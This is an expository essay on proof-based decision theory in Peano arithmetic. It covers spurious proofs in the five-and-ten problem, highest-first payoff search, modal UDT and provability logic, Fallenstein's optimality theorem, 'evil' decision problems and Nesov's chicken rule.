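To predict the agent's choice, Benson-Tilsen ranks payoffs with the tie rule built in. A payoff for one action outranks a payoff for another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and its action has the higher number. Three definitions follow:

- Action a is *above* action b if a's true payoff outranks b's true payoff. Otherwise a is *below* b.
- Action a *dominates* action b if a's true payoff and a's first payoff both outrank b's first payoff.
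- Action a is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The definition of domination does not mention b's true payoff, so an action that yields a million can still be dominated by one that yields 1, if 0 is the first payoff the agent checks for the better action.

The agent never takes a dominated action. Suppose a dominates b, and suppose PA proved that the agent doesn't take b. Then every claim about b's payoff would be provable, so the agent would store the first payoff it tries for b. For a, it would store either the first payoff it tries or the true one, and both outrank what it stored for b. So the agent would not take b. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that if "the agent doesn't take b" is provable, then the agent doesn't take b. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take b. Since PA is sound, the agent doesn't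 take b.

Lemma 4.4 states that the agent always takes a safe action. The argument above proves half of this, that the agent can't take an action dominated by one below it. For the other half, suppose the agent takes an action a that does not dominate some action b above it.

1. The agent takes a, so the payoff it stored for a is the true one. Otherwise PA would have proved something false.
2. The payoff it stored for b must lose to a's true payoff. It is therefore not b's true payoff, and by Lemma 4.1 it is b's first payoff.
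3. So a's true payoff outranks b's first payoff. Since a does not dominate b, a's first payoff must lose to b's first payoff.
4. The agent really did store b's first payoff, and PA can verify this, because the proof behind it can be checked mechanically.
5. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take a, the agent would store a's first payoff, which loses to what it stored for b. So it would not take a.
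6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take a. But the agent takes a, so PA would be unsound.

Step 4 uses a spurious proof about the better action b to start a spurious argument against a, so spurious arguments can help the agent as well as harm it.

By Theorem 4.5, the agent takes the unique safe action. The agent always takes some action, and by Lemma 4.4 that action is safe. Only one action can be safe. If a is safe, it dominates every action above it, so none of those is safe. An action below a would have to dominate a to be safe, and a's safety rules that out.

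The definitions give an equivalent recipe that is easier to use. Cross out every action that some other action dominates, and of those left, take the one with the highest true payoff. The following example has invented numbers:

| Action | First payoff tried | True payoff | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The agent takes action 2 and gets 7, although action 1 pays 10. If the first payoff on the list for action 1 were 8 instead of 4, no other action's true payoff would outrank it, so action 1 would no longer be dominated and the agent would take it. A first payoff of 7 would not be enough, because action 2 pays 7 and wins ties against action 1.

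Given the lists and the true payoffs, one can predict the agent's choice without searching for a proof, by comparing each action in turn with the best so far. Action A defeats action B if A dominates B, or if A is above B and B does not dominate A. Benson-Tilsen shows that this relation is transitive, so a single pass is enough.

### The five-and-ten problem, case by case

In the five-and-ten problem, the true payoffs are 5 and 10. The agent takes the $5 exactly when the $5 dominates the $10. This requires the first payoff tried for the $10 to be lower than both the $5's true payoff and the first payoff tried for the $5.

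With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, the theorem gives these results if ties go to the $10:

| First payoff tried for the $10 | $5 list starts with 0 | $5 list starts with 5 | $5 list starts with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes $10 | takes $5 | takes $5 |
| 5 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| 10 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

The agent takes the $5 in 2 of the 9 cases. If ties go to the $5 instead, it takes the $5 in 5 of the 9:

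| First payoff tried for the $10 | $5 list starts with 0 | $5 list starts with 5 | $5 list starts with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes $5 | takes $5 | takes $5 |
| 5 | takes $10 | takes $5 | takes $5 |
| 10 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

A programmer might well have the agent count up from 0 for both notes. The tie rule, such as "in a tie, return the higher-numbered action", then determines the choice by itself. The agent takes the $10 if ties go to the $10, and the $5 if they go to the $5. The rule matters even though the true payoffs aren't tied, because the spurious argument has to cover the possibility that the agent stores 0 for both notes, which it never actually does.

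The second row of the second table shows a case where a spurious argument leads the agent to the better action. The list for the $10 starts with 5, the list for the $5 starts with 0, and ties go to the $5. Suppose the agent took the $5. It would have stored 5 for the $5, which is true, and a spurious 5 for the $10, since it would have taken the $10 if it had stored 10 for it. PA could verify the stored 5 for the $10. If PA then proved that the agent doesn't take the $5, the agent would store 0 for the $5 and take the $10. By Löb's theorem, the agent doesn't take the $5, which contradicts the supposition, so it takes the $10. If the list for the $5 started with 5, this argument would fail, because the agent would store 5 for both actions and the tie would go to the $5.

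When each list starts with its note's true payoff (5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10), the agent takes the $10 under both tie rules. In general, if every list starts with its action's true payoff, an action can dominate only actions with lower payoffs, so the agent takes the best one. But a programmer who could arrange the lists this way would already know each action's payoff and wouldn't need the agent.

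### Starting from the top

A programmer who knows only the actions and the possible payoffs needs an order that works whatever the true payoffs are. Benson-Tilsen solves this by putting a symbol ∞, larger than every number, at the start of every list. No true payoff outranks ∞, so no action dominates any other, and the agent takes the action with the highest true payoff.

No action yields a utility of ∞, so PA can prove that taking a leads to ∞ only if it proves that the agent doesn't take a. Searching for a proof of the first claim therefore tests whether PA proves the second. If the search succeeded, the agent would take a even though PA proves that it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen accordingly describes this search as analogous to the chicken rule.

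If there is a largest possible payoff, the agent can start with that instead of ∞. One action may then dominate another, but only if the dominating action's true payoff is the maximum, so the agent loses nothing. The two versions still differ in what PA can prove about the agent. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem both lists start with 10 and ties go to the $10. The agent's first search for the $10 finds a non-spurious proof, so it stores 10. It can store at most 10 for the $5, so it takes the $10 even if there is a tie. PA can check all this and so proves that the agent takes the $10. PA therefore also proves "A()=5 implies U()=10", and the agent stores that spurious 10 for the $5. The proof is harmless here, and PA would not prove the statement if both lists started with ∞.

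In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst, checks each policy in turn, and returns the first one that provably leads to the outcome. Citing Benson-Tilsen, they argue that PA cannot prove that the agent rejects any particular policy, because the agent would then return that policy. In the five-and-ten problem, this is true only if the agent checks the $5 first. A proof that it rejects the $5 would then make "the $5 leads to 10" provable, and the agent would return the $5 before checking the $10. If the agent checks the $10 first, it finds a proof that the $10 leads to 10 and stops, so PA proves that it takes the $10 and rejects the $5. The agent takes the $10 in either order, so their conclusion that it finds the best policy still holds even when this step of the argument fails.

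### Is highest-first the only order that always works?

According to Corollary 4.6, given only the actions and the possible payoffs, starting every list with ∞ or with the least upper bound of the payoffs is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available payoff.

The proof starts with the action b whose first payoff ranks lowest, and assumes that some possible payoff y is larger than this first payoff. If another action a has a true payoff of y, then a dominates b, because a's true payoff and first payoff both outrank b's first payoff. The agent therefore never takes b. But b's true payoff might be higher than y, in which case the agent misses the best action.

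The last step assumes that a payoff higher than y is possible. If the payoffs have no maximum, a higher one always exists, and the proof is correct. If the only payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and the first payoff for b is 5, then y has to be 10, and no higher payoff is possible.

Whether this gap makes a difference can be checked by hand. The following calculation is not in Benson-Tilsen's report, but it uses only Theorem 4.5. There are two actions and three possible payoffs, so there are 9 possible universes, one for each pair of true payoffs. For each pair of first payoffs, the table gives the number of universes in which the agent gets less than the maximum:

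| First payoff tried for the action that loses ties | Tie-winner's list starts with 0 | Tie-winner's list starts with 5 | Tie-winner's list starts with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the nine strategies always lead the agent to a best action. One starts both lists with 10, as the corollary requires. The other starts with 10 for the action that loses ties, L, and with 5 for the action that wins them, W. With this second strategy, W cannot dominate L, because W's first payoff of 5 is not higher than 10. L dominates W only if L's true payoff is more than 5, which means it is 10, so L is a best action. In every other universe neither action dominates the other, and the agent takes the one with the higher true payoff.

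The top row shows the worst mistake. If the list for L starts with 0, then W dominates L in every universe, since W's payoffs are all at least 0 and ties go to W. So the agent takes W even when W yields 0 and L yields 10.

So the word "only" in the corollary is too strong when the list of payoffs is finite. With any number of actions and any finite list of payoffs, each action's list must start with the highest payoff, except that the list for the action that wins every tie may start with the second highest. To see that no other starting payoffs work, let b be the action whose first payoff ranks lowest, and suppose this payoff is below the maximum.

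- If b's first payoff is lower than the second-highest payoff, let some other action truly pay the second highest and let b pay the maximum, with every remaining action paying less than the maximum. The other action dominates b, and the agent misses the maximum.
- If b's first payoff is the second highest and some action a wins ties against b, let a truly pay the second highest and b the maximum, and again let the rest pay less. Then a dominates b because it wins the tie, and the agent misses the maximum again.
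- If b's first payoff is the second highest and b wins every tie, the other first payoffs can outrank it only by being the maximum. This is the exception in the table.

Another exception applies if the agent may ask about payoffs that no action can produce, as it does when it asks about ∞. In the same example, both lists could start with 7. The only true payoff that beats 7 is 10, so an action that dominates another already yields the maximum. The first question needs a number higher than every true payoff below the maximum, and ∞ works even when the payoffs are unknown.

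These exceptions depend on details that don't matter in highest-first search. Starting with 7 is safe only because no action can yield 7, 8 or 9. If an action could yield 8, the agent could take it and miss the 10. Starting with 5 for the action that wins ties is safe only under the tie rule it was designed for. Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $10 and 10 first for the $5, with ties going to the $10. It takes the $10, but it would take the $5 if someone changed the tie rule to favour the $5 without changing the search orders.

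## Why does trying the best outcome first work, and for which problems?

Benson-Tilsen's agent stores a payoff for every action and compares the stored payoffs at the end. Modal UDT compares nothing. It is the best-to-worst search that Soares and Fallenstein describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with actions in place of policies:

```
UDT():
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in order:
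            if PA proves "UDT()=a implies U()=o", return a
    return the default action
```

Both lists are finite, and the agent has a provability oracle. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein use the loop to define what it means to choose the best action, and they accept that no computer could run it.

### Why the first proof is safe

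Modal UDT, like the agent that looks for a proof of one fixed goal, relies only on a claim about the action it takes. So if PA is sound, it gets the outcome it proved that action would lead to.

In the five-and-ten problem, the outcomes are 10, 5 and 0. Suppose the agent checks the $5 before the $10.

1. It checks whether taking the $5 leads to 10. If PA proved this, the agent would take the $5 and get 5, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so there is no such proof.
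2. It checks whether taking the $10 leads to 10. This follows from the code of U(), so the agent takes the $10.

The loop ends before it checks whether taking the $10 leads to 0, the claim that misled Demski and Garrabrant's agent. More generally, if PA can prove an action's true payoff, the loop stops at that proof or earlier, and stopping earlier gives the agent an outcome at least as good. So no spurious proof can leave the agent with less than the best true payoff that PA can prove.

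Spurious proofs may still exist, like the harmless one that gives the $5 a payoff of 10 when the agent checks the $10 first. However, either the agent gets the best possible outcome, or PA proves no spurious claims about its actions. Fallenstein pointed this out in the comments on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, where Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, had presented the first version of modal UDT and initially described spurious claims as unprovable in it. If PA proves that the agent rejects some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome, so the loop stops during its first round. Abram Demski described this in the same thread as an implicit chicken rule.

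Slepnev's version collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome instead of stopping at the first proof. It then picks the action with the best outcome, breaking ties by a fixed order. If the loop has an oracle, tries outcomes from best to worst, and lists actions in the tie-breaking order, it stops at the pair Slepnev's version would pick, so stopping early doesn't change the choice.

### The same loop with the outcomes reversed

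Suppose the loop tries 0 first, then 5, then 10. If the agent found a proof that taking one of the notes leads to 0, it would take that note and get $5 or $10. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so soundness rules out such a proof. At 5, the agent finds the straightforward proof that taking the $5 leads to 5, and takes the $5. This happens even if it checks the $10 first in that round, because soundness also rules out a proof that taking the $10 leads to 5.

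Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the $5 under a bad search order because it stores a spurious payoff for the $10, while the reversed loop takes the $5 because of a true claim with a true premise. The loop's search order amounts to a preference for low payoffs, and it reliably acts on that preference. It takes the $10 in the three orders of 0, 5 and 10 that put 10 before 5, and the $5 in the other three. The order of the two notes doesn't affect the result.

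Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the loop with a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The loop tries 3 first and finds no proof that either action leads to it, because the two agents always do the same thing. It then proves that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. If the loop tried the worst outcome first, it would find no proof for 0, then prove that defecting leads to 1, and the agent would defect.

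### Why the loop cannot judge other agents

The safety argument works only if the agent running the loop is the one whose action the sentences describe. Soares and Fallenstein give an example where it isn't. The actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. Someone runs the loop to find out what this program should have done, and the loop checks Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The loop therefore names Med as the best action.

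If the program had run the loop itself, it would have returned Med on finding this proof, and PA would have proved something false. But the program returns Low whatever the loop finds, so the premise stays false and the spurious proof can exist without PA proving anything false.

### The logic of provability

Fallenstein's results about modal UDT use provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a modal logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. The system is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters that stand for sentences, the symbols ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and □. GL adds two axioms and one rule to ordinary propositional logic:

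- □(p → q) → (□p → □q). If "p implies q" and p both have proofs, then q has one.
- □(□p → p) → □p. This is Löb's theorem.
- If GL proves a formula, it also proves that formula with □ in front.

GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences. This lets one reason about what PA proves without handling the number codes of proofs. For example, □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

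Self-referring programs become equations in GL. The forum post *From halting oracles to modal logic* demonstrates this with a universe that returns 10 for one action and 5 for the other, which is the five-and-ten problem under another name. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $10 leads to 10, then for a proof that taking the $5 does, and takes the $5 if it finds neither. Let a stand for "the agent takes the $10" and u for "the payoff is 10".

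1. From the universe's code, u ↔ a.
2. From the agent's code, a ↔ □(a → u).
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a).
4. PA proves a → a, so the right-hand side is true, and PA can prove that it is. The solution is ⊤: the agent provably takes the $10.

By the fixed point theorem for GL, an equation like this has a solution whenever the letter being solved for appears only inside boxes. For any such formula F(p), there is a formula H, not containing p, for which GL proves H ↔ F(H). GL also proves that any two solutions are equivalent. A modal agent's formulas refer to its universe only inside boxes, because the agent cannot run the universe, which may contain the agent itself, and can only ask the oracle about sentences that describe it. The universe can run the agent, so the agent's action may also appear outside boxes in the universe's formulas.

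If the agent checks the $5 first, it takes the $10 if and only if PA does not prove that taking the $5 leads to 10. Since the payoff is 10 exactly when the agent takes the $10, "taking the $5 leads to 10" is equivalent to a. The equation becomes a ↔ ¬□a, so a is Gödel's sentence, which is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it. The equation's solution in GL is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the agent still takes the $10, but PA can't prove this, although it can when the agent checks the $10 first.

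GL is decidable, meaning a program can determine, for any formula, whether it is a theorem. Fallenstein and Soares used this to write a short program that computes what modal UDT does in a given decision problem.

### Problems that reward only the action

A decision problem, in this setting, is a universe with an empty slot for an agent. It is *provably extensional* if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. With two actions and two outcomes, let P(a) mean that an agent whose action is described by a gets the better outcome. The condition is then that GL proves

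(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

This formalizes the idea that in a fair problem, an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. The condition holds if the agent's action appears only outside boxes in the universe's formulas, as it does when the universe simply runs the agent. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is just an extra call to the agent, so the problem is provably extensional.

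A universe that searches for proofs about the agent may pay two agents differently even if they take the same action. For example, suppose a universe pays 10 if PA proves that the agent takes the $10. One agent takes the $10 if and only if ⊤ is true, and another takes it if and only if ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) is true. Both formulas are true, so both agents take the $10. But PA proves only the first formula, so the universe pays only the first agent.

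The loop can fail even on a provably extensional problem. In the universe from the discussion of proof length, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, but PA cannot prove that action 1 leads to 10, so the loop moves on to outcome 5 and takes action 2.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein's theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an extra axiom), gets the best outcome any agent can get. The agent can do this search within PA, because PA+φ proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that φ implies it.

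In a provably extensional problem, each action a leads to the same outcome f(a) for every agent that takes it. The formula φ is the payoff table, which states f(a) for every action a. Let o* be the best outcome in the table and a* the first action that leads to it.

1. Suppose that modal UDT takes a*. It then does the same as an agent that always takes a*, and by provable extensionality it gets the same outcome. According to φ, that outcome is o*. So PA+φ proves "if UDT takes a*, the outcome is o*".
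2. The loop therefore stops at a* and o*, if it has not stopped before.
3. If it stops earlier, at an action a and an outcome o, the agent takes a. PA is sound and φ is true, so everything PA+φ proves is true, and the outcome is o.
4. Since the loop tries the best outcomes first, o is at least as good as o*. No agent gets anything better than o*, so o is as good as o*.

In the example above, the table includes the fact that action 1 yields 10, which amounts to the consistency of PA. With that fact as an axiom, the agent proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes action 1.

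*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version of the theorem, suggested by Paul Christiano, that doesn't require the whole table. On any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal agent if modal UDT's proof system is sound and can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome it gets. This version addresses the possible objection that the axiom simply gives the agent the answer.

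Suppose the system proves that the rival takes action r and gets outcome s. By provable extensionality, it also proves that if modal UDT takes r, the outcome is s. So the loop either stops at the pair r and s or has already stopped at an outcome at least as good. The agent needs no information about any other action.

### One kind of axiom is enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out that the payoff table is also unnecessary as an axiom. The notation □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency, and so on. Because PA is sound, all of these are false, so each ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true and can safely be added to PA. Adding ¬□ⁿ⊥ gives the system usually called PA+n. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

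Every GL formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Once n is at least the number of boxes in the longest of these, PA+n proves that every □ᵏ⊥ in the combination is false, which settles whether the whole formula is true. The payoff table is a true formula without letters, so PA+n proves it for every large enough n. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* calls the underlying fact an unpublished folk theorem, but according to a note added below the post, it already appears in the logician George Boolos's work.

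This largely answers the objection that the axiom contains the solution, because ¬□ⁿ⊥ does not mention the problem. The designer still has to choose n, and for any n, there is a universe that requires it. In the example above, 1 is enough. Like the length limit in Slepnev's first agent, n is a constant that has to be large enough for a problem the designer may not have seen.

### The chicken rule gets the same guarantee

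According to a second note below that post, Fallenstein verified that the optimality result should also work for modal UDT with the chicken rule. The post gives no proof, but the argument is short. As in Slepnev's oracle agent, the chicken rule ensures that each action has at most one provable outcome. The first step of the optimality theorem's proof shows that PA+φ proves the true outcome of every action. The agent therefore takes the action whose true outcome is best.

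This agent can look for outcomes in any order, so the theorem doesn't single out highest-first search as the correct procedure. This fits Benson-Tilsen's comparison between starting every list with ∞ and playing chicken.

When Slepnev first moved the agent into provability logic, he said that it no longer had the chicken rule and that he couldn't remember why the rule had been needed. Fallenstein replied that the earlier oracle agent looked for only one payoff per action, and guessed that the other formulation hadn't been obvious at the time.

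### Evil problems

The theorem lets the designer choose the axioms after seeing the problem. If the designer must fix the agent first, someone can always construct a problem that defeats it. The LessWrong user drnickbone described such problems informally, and Fallenstein formalised them in GL as "evil" decision problems.

The universe computes the action that a particular agent T would take in this same problem and compares it with the action of the agent that is playing. The player gets the best outcome if the two actions differ and the second best if they match. T always matches itself, so it gets the second best, while an agent that takes a different action gets the best. The problem is provably extensional, because T's action is fixed and the universe uses the player only by running it.

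Suppose T is modal UDT with PA as its proof system, there are two actions, and the payoffs are 10 for differing and 5 for matching. What the agent does can be worked out by hand:

1. When the agent plays against its own prediction, it always gets 5, and PA can prove this. So PA proves "action a leads to 10" only if it proves that the agent doesn't take a.
2. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, the agent's first check would succeed and it would take action 1. PA would have proved something false.
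3. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 2, the agent's second check would succeed and it would take action 2. Again PA would have proved something false.
4. So the loop finds nothing for 10 and moves on to 5. PA proves that action 1 leads to 5, and the agent takes action 1.

This argument cannot be carried out in PA, because step 2 relies on the consistency of PA and step 3 also relies on the consistency of PA+1. PA+2 has both as axioms, so it proves that the PA-based agent takes action 1. A version of modal UDT that searches in PA+2 can therefore prove that action 2 leads to 10, and it takes action 2. This stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, which a still stronger agent can solve.

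One reader of Fallenstein's construction argued that such cases don't show that the losing agent lacks wisdom. On this view, the problem contains a question slightly too hard for that agent, and the winner does better because it knows something the loser doesn't. The losing agent could do as well if it were told what the winner would do. Christiano's version of the theorem gives the agent this kind of information.

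Whether an evil problem counts against an agent also depends on what the agent is compared with. The optimality theorem compares it with other agents. One could also compare the agent's action with its other possible actions. In its own evil problem, the agent would not have done better by acting differently, because the prediction would have changed along with the action. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran discussed both comparisons while working on the first version of the theorem during Easwaran's two-day visit. They chose to compare agents because it seemed easier to reason about.

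The same post proposes a definition for comparing actions. Action a leads to outcome o if PA proves that taking a results in o and doesn't prove that the agent won't take a. If every action leads to some outcome, the loop takes the action with the best one. It stops at that outcome at the latest, and it can't stop earlier because then some action would lead to a better outcome. The post calls this result rather trivial and warns that the definition sometimes gives an answer that seems wrong.

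### When the universe predicts the agent by proof

Stronger axioms solve each evil problem, but they don't help with an example by Patrick LaVictoire in which an agent chooses between actions a and b. Universe 1 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes a, and universe 2 gives it if PA proves that the agent takes b. An agent that always takes a succeeds in universe 1, and one that always takes b succeeds in universe 2, but LaVictoire showed that no modal agent succeeds in both.

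1. Suppose PA is inconsistent. PA then proves everything, so the oracle answers "yes" to every question, and the agent's code fixes its action regardless of the universe. So if PA is inconsistent, the agent takes the same action in both universes. PA can prove this conditional.
2. Suppose the agent succeeds in both universes. Then PA proves that it takes a in universe 1 and b in universe 2.
3. So PA proves that the two actions differ, and with step 1 it proves its own consistency.
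4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent. But PA is consistent, so the agent does not succeed in both.

An agent that searches in PA+n also fails, because it too would get only "yes" answers if PA were inconsistent. Neither universe is provably extensional, because the payoff depends on whether PA can prove which action the agent takes.

A comment in the discussion of a follow-up post, *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, suggests that an agent could succeed in both universes if the universes searched for proofs in PA+100. The agent would do one thing if its own search succeeded and another if it failed. But LaVictoire's argument also applies here. If PA+100 were inconsistent, PA could prove this by exhibiting the contradiction, and could therefore prove that both universes give the good outcome. An agent that learns about its universe only through proofs would get the same answers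 in both and take the same action. So if PA+100 proved that the agent takes a in one universe and b in the other, it would prove its own consistency.

The follow-up post uses this kind of reasoning to argue against the idea that a predictor with enough extra axioms can always work out what modal UDT will do. Its agent is an "escalating" version of modal UDT that moves to a stronger system with each search but never reaches PA+100. In the post's example, taking α pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β. If PA+100 were inconsistent, PA would prove that α pays 10, and the agent would take α. PA+100 therefore cannot prove that the agent takes β without proving its own consistency. The post also describes a universe in which the predictor does foresee the escalating agent's action, but an agent that always takes α still gets a better outcome.

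## What happens if the agent defies every proof about its own action?

Modal UDT does badly in LaVictoire's universes because they reward an agent whose action PA can prove. Under the chicken rule, an agent that finds a proof that it will not do a does a at once, so PA cannot prove that the agent will reject any of its actions. Nesov came up with the rule, and in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he recalls formulating it that April, for agents without an oracle, as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". A few days before the post, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much neater result there.

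The agent in that post works in three steps, where S is a formal system such as PA:

```
A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A()≠a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u"
        (if some action has none, give up)
    return the action with the largest payoff found
```

### Two lemmas about Newcomb's problem

Slepnev proves that the agent takes the closed box alone (action 1) in the program version of Newcomb's problem. The proof has two lemmas.

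The first lemma states that S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Both implications follow from the code of U(). According to Slepnev, it seems to be enough for S to prove that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so that the predictor's call to A() and the agent's own call return the same value.

The second lemma states that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved "A()=1 implies U()=42".

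1. U() cannot return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S proves A()≠1.
2. The agent finds this proof in its first step and returns 1.
3. S has then proved something false. If S is sound, this can't happen.

The same argument works for action 2. The agent therefore finds 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and returns 1.

The second lemma makes the search order irrelevant. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent tries the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 in that order for both notes, with ties going to the $5. Benson-Tilsen's agent takes the $5 under this order because it stores a spurious 0 for the $10. With the chicken rule, when the agent asks whether taking the $10 leads to each payoff, the oracle answers "no" for 0 and 5 and "yes" for 10. Any other order would give the same payoff, since only one is provable.

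The rule blocks the Löbian argument for taking the $5. That argument requires PA to prove that if "the agent takes the $5" is provable, then the agent takes the $5. But if PA proved that an agent with the rule takes the $5, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking the $10.

### Does it matter which action the agent checks first?

According to a reply in the thread, if S proves both A()≠1 and A()≠2, the agent returns whichever action it checks first, but this doesn't matter because it can only happen if S is unsound. Other commenters worked out how unsound S would have to be. Suppose the agent checks action 1 and then action 2.

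1. If S proves A()≠1, the agent returns 1. S can verify this from the code and the proof, so it also proves A()=1. S is therefore inconsistent.
2. If S is consistent and proves A()≠2, the agent returns 2. From the code, S proves that the agent returns 2 unless A()≠1 is provable. Since S proves A()≠2, it must also prove that A()≠1 is provable. By the first line, which S can verify too, S proves its own inconsistency.

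A consistent system can prove its own inconsistency. One example is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An agent that uses this system takes action 2 whatever the payoffs are. The system proves that everything is provable, so it proves that the agent plays chicken on action 1 and returns 1. It therefore proves A()≠2, and the agent returns 2. If the agent checked the actions in the opposite order, it would always take action 1. So the order in which the first step checks actions can determine what the agent does, but only if the agent reasons from false axioms.

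The two lines above also determine how much extra strength a system needs to predict the agent. The agent defies a proof only if PA is inconsistent or proves its own inconsistency. PA+2's axioms rule out both, so it proves that an agent with two actions never uses its first step. In Newcomb's problem, PA+2 then proves that the agent takes only the closed box. PA itself proves neither the second lemma nor the agent's choice.

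### The rule without an oracle

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) adapts the chicken rule to agents without an oracle. It starts from the halting problem. No algorithm can predict whether every program halts, because a program could simulate the algorithm on itself and do the opposite. Nesov calls this trick the diagonal step. It also works against weaker predictors, as long as the agent has enough computing power to simulate them. The chicken rule applies the diagonal step to the agent's own proof search.

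Without an oracle, the agent can't make its action unprovable, because its run is finite and a proof in S can trace it. But the proof does harm only if the agent finds it before acting, so the agent has to protect itself only until it acts.

Suppose S enumerates proofs in order of length and the longest honest proof the agent needs has length L. The agent can act once it has gone through all proofs up to length L, which takes N steps. So it first runs the search for N steps, and if it finds a proof that it will take some action, it takes a different one. If S is sound, the agent finds no such proof.

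This isn't quite enough, because the agent could still find a proof of a spurious payoff within N steps. Combining it with the proof of the same action's true payoff gives a disproof of the action that is only slightly longer than 2L. The agent's diagonal step therefore checks for disproofs over a longer search of M steps, which covers this length too. A proof of a spurious payoff within the first N steps would then trigger the diagonal step, which can't happen if S is sound.

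Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest proofs take 300 symbols. A guard that covers all proofs up to 700 symbols is then enough. Doubling the length limit roughly squares the number of candidate proofs. In the version of the five-and-ten problem with hard-to-read code, the honest proof took 60,000 symbols and the spurious one 4,500. A 700-symbol guard would not help there, and the agent could act on the spurious proof long before it reached the honest one. The guard's limit would have to exceed 120,000 symbols.

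Vladimir_Nesov describes this as the same guarantee the oracle gives, except that it requires knowing L. The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, from the same month, doesn't need to know L beforehand because it measures L as it searches.

The order in which the inference system lists theorems also matters. In Newcomb's problem, someone could build a correct inference system that lists "A()=1 implies U()=0" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" first. An unguarded agent that acts on the first payoffs it finds would then take both boxes.

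### Following the rule without stating it

Modal UDT follows the rule implicitly because it searches for the best outcome first, so later versions of the agent could drop the explicit step. In 2023 a LessWrong user who hadn't heard of the rule proposed the same idea as a way to prevent spurious proofs. Someone replied that the rule had served this purpose in 2011, but that agents written in provability logic don't need it. They added that the result holds without an oracle if one uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length.

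Removing the first step doesn't work. One reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested removing it and having the agent choose the action with the best payoff among those that S doesn't prove it will reject. Nesov objected that S's proofs would then determine the choice, and the agent would be asking "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?" instead of what it should do.

The five-and-ten problem supports his claim. The suggestion doesn't cover the case in which S rejects every action, so suppose the agent then takes the $5.

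1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then it proves that the agent rejects the $10, so the agent strikes the $10 off its list.
2. If the $5 is still on the list, the agent takes it. If PA has ruled out the $5 as well, the agent takes it as its fallback.
3. So if "the agent takes the $5" is provable, the agent takes the $5. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes the $5.

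If the fallback were the $10, the same argument would show that the agent takes the $10, since the payoffs don't affect the result.

### What would happen in a world where the agent did otherwise?

The chicken rule guarantees that, for every action a, adding the axiom A()=a to S gives a consistent theory. Nesov first thought this might solve a long-standing problem, because each such theory could describe what would happen if the agent did a. He soon found the construction less interesting than he had hoped. Replacing the agent with an equivalent one that S can't analyse gives something similar, but this requires finding every copy of the agent in the universe, which is the difficult part.

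Fallenstein asked what these theories describe. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others also contain infinitely large "numbers", some of which can encode "proofs" that don't correspond to any real proof. PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. So when a proof-based agent proves that action a leads to payoff u, U() returns u in every model in which the agent does a.

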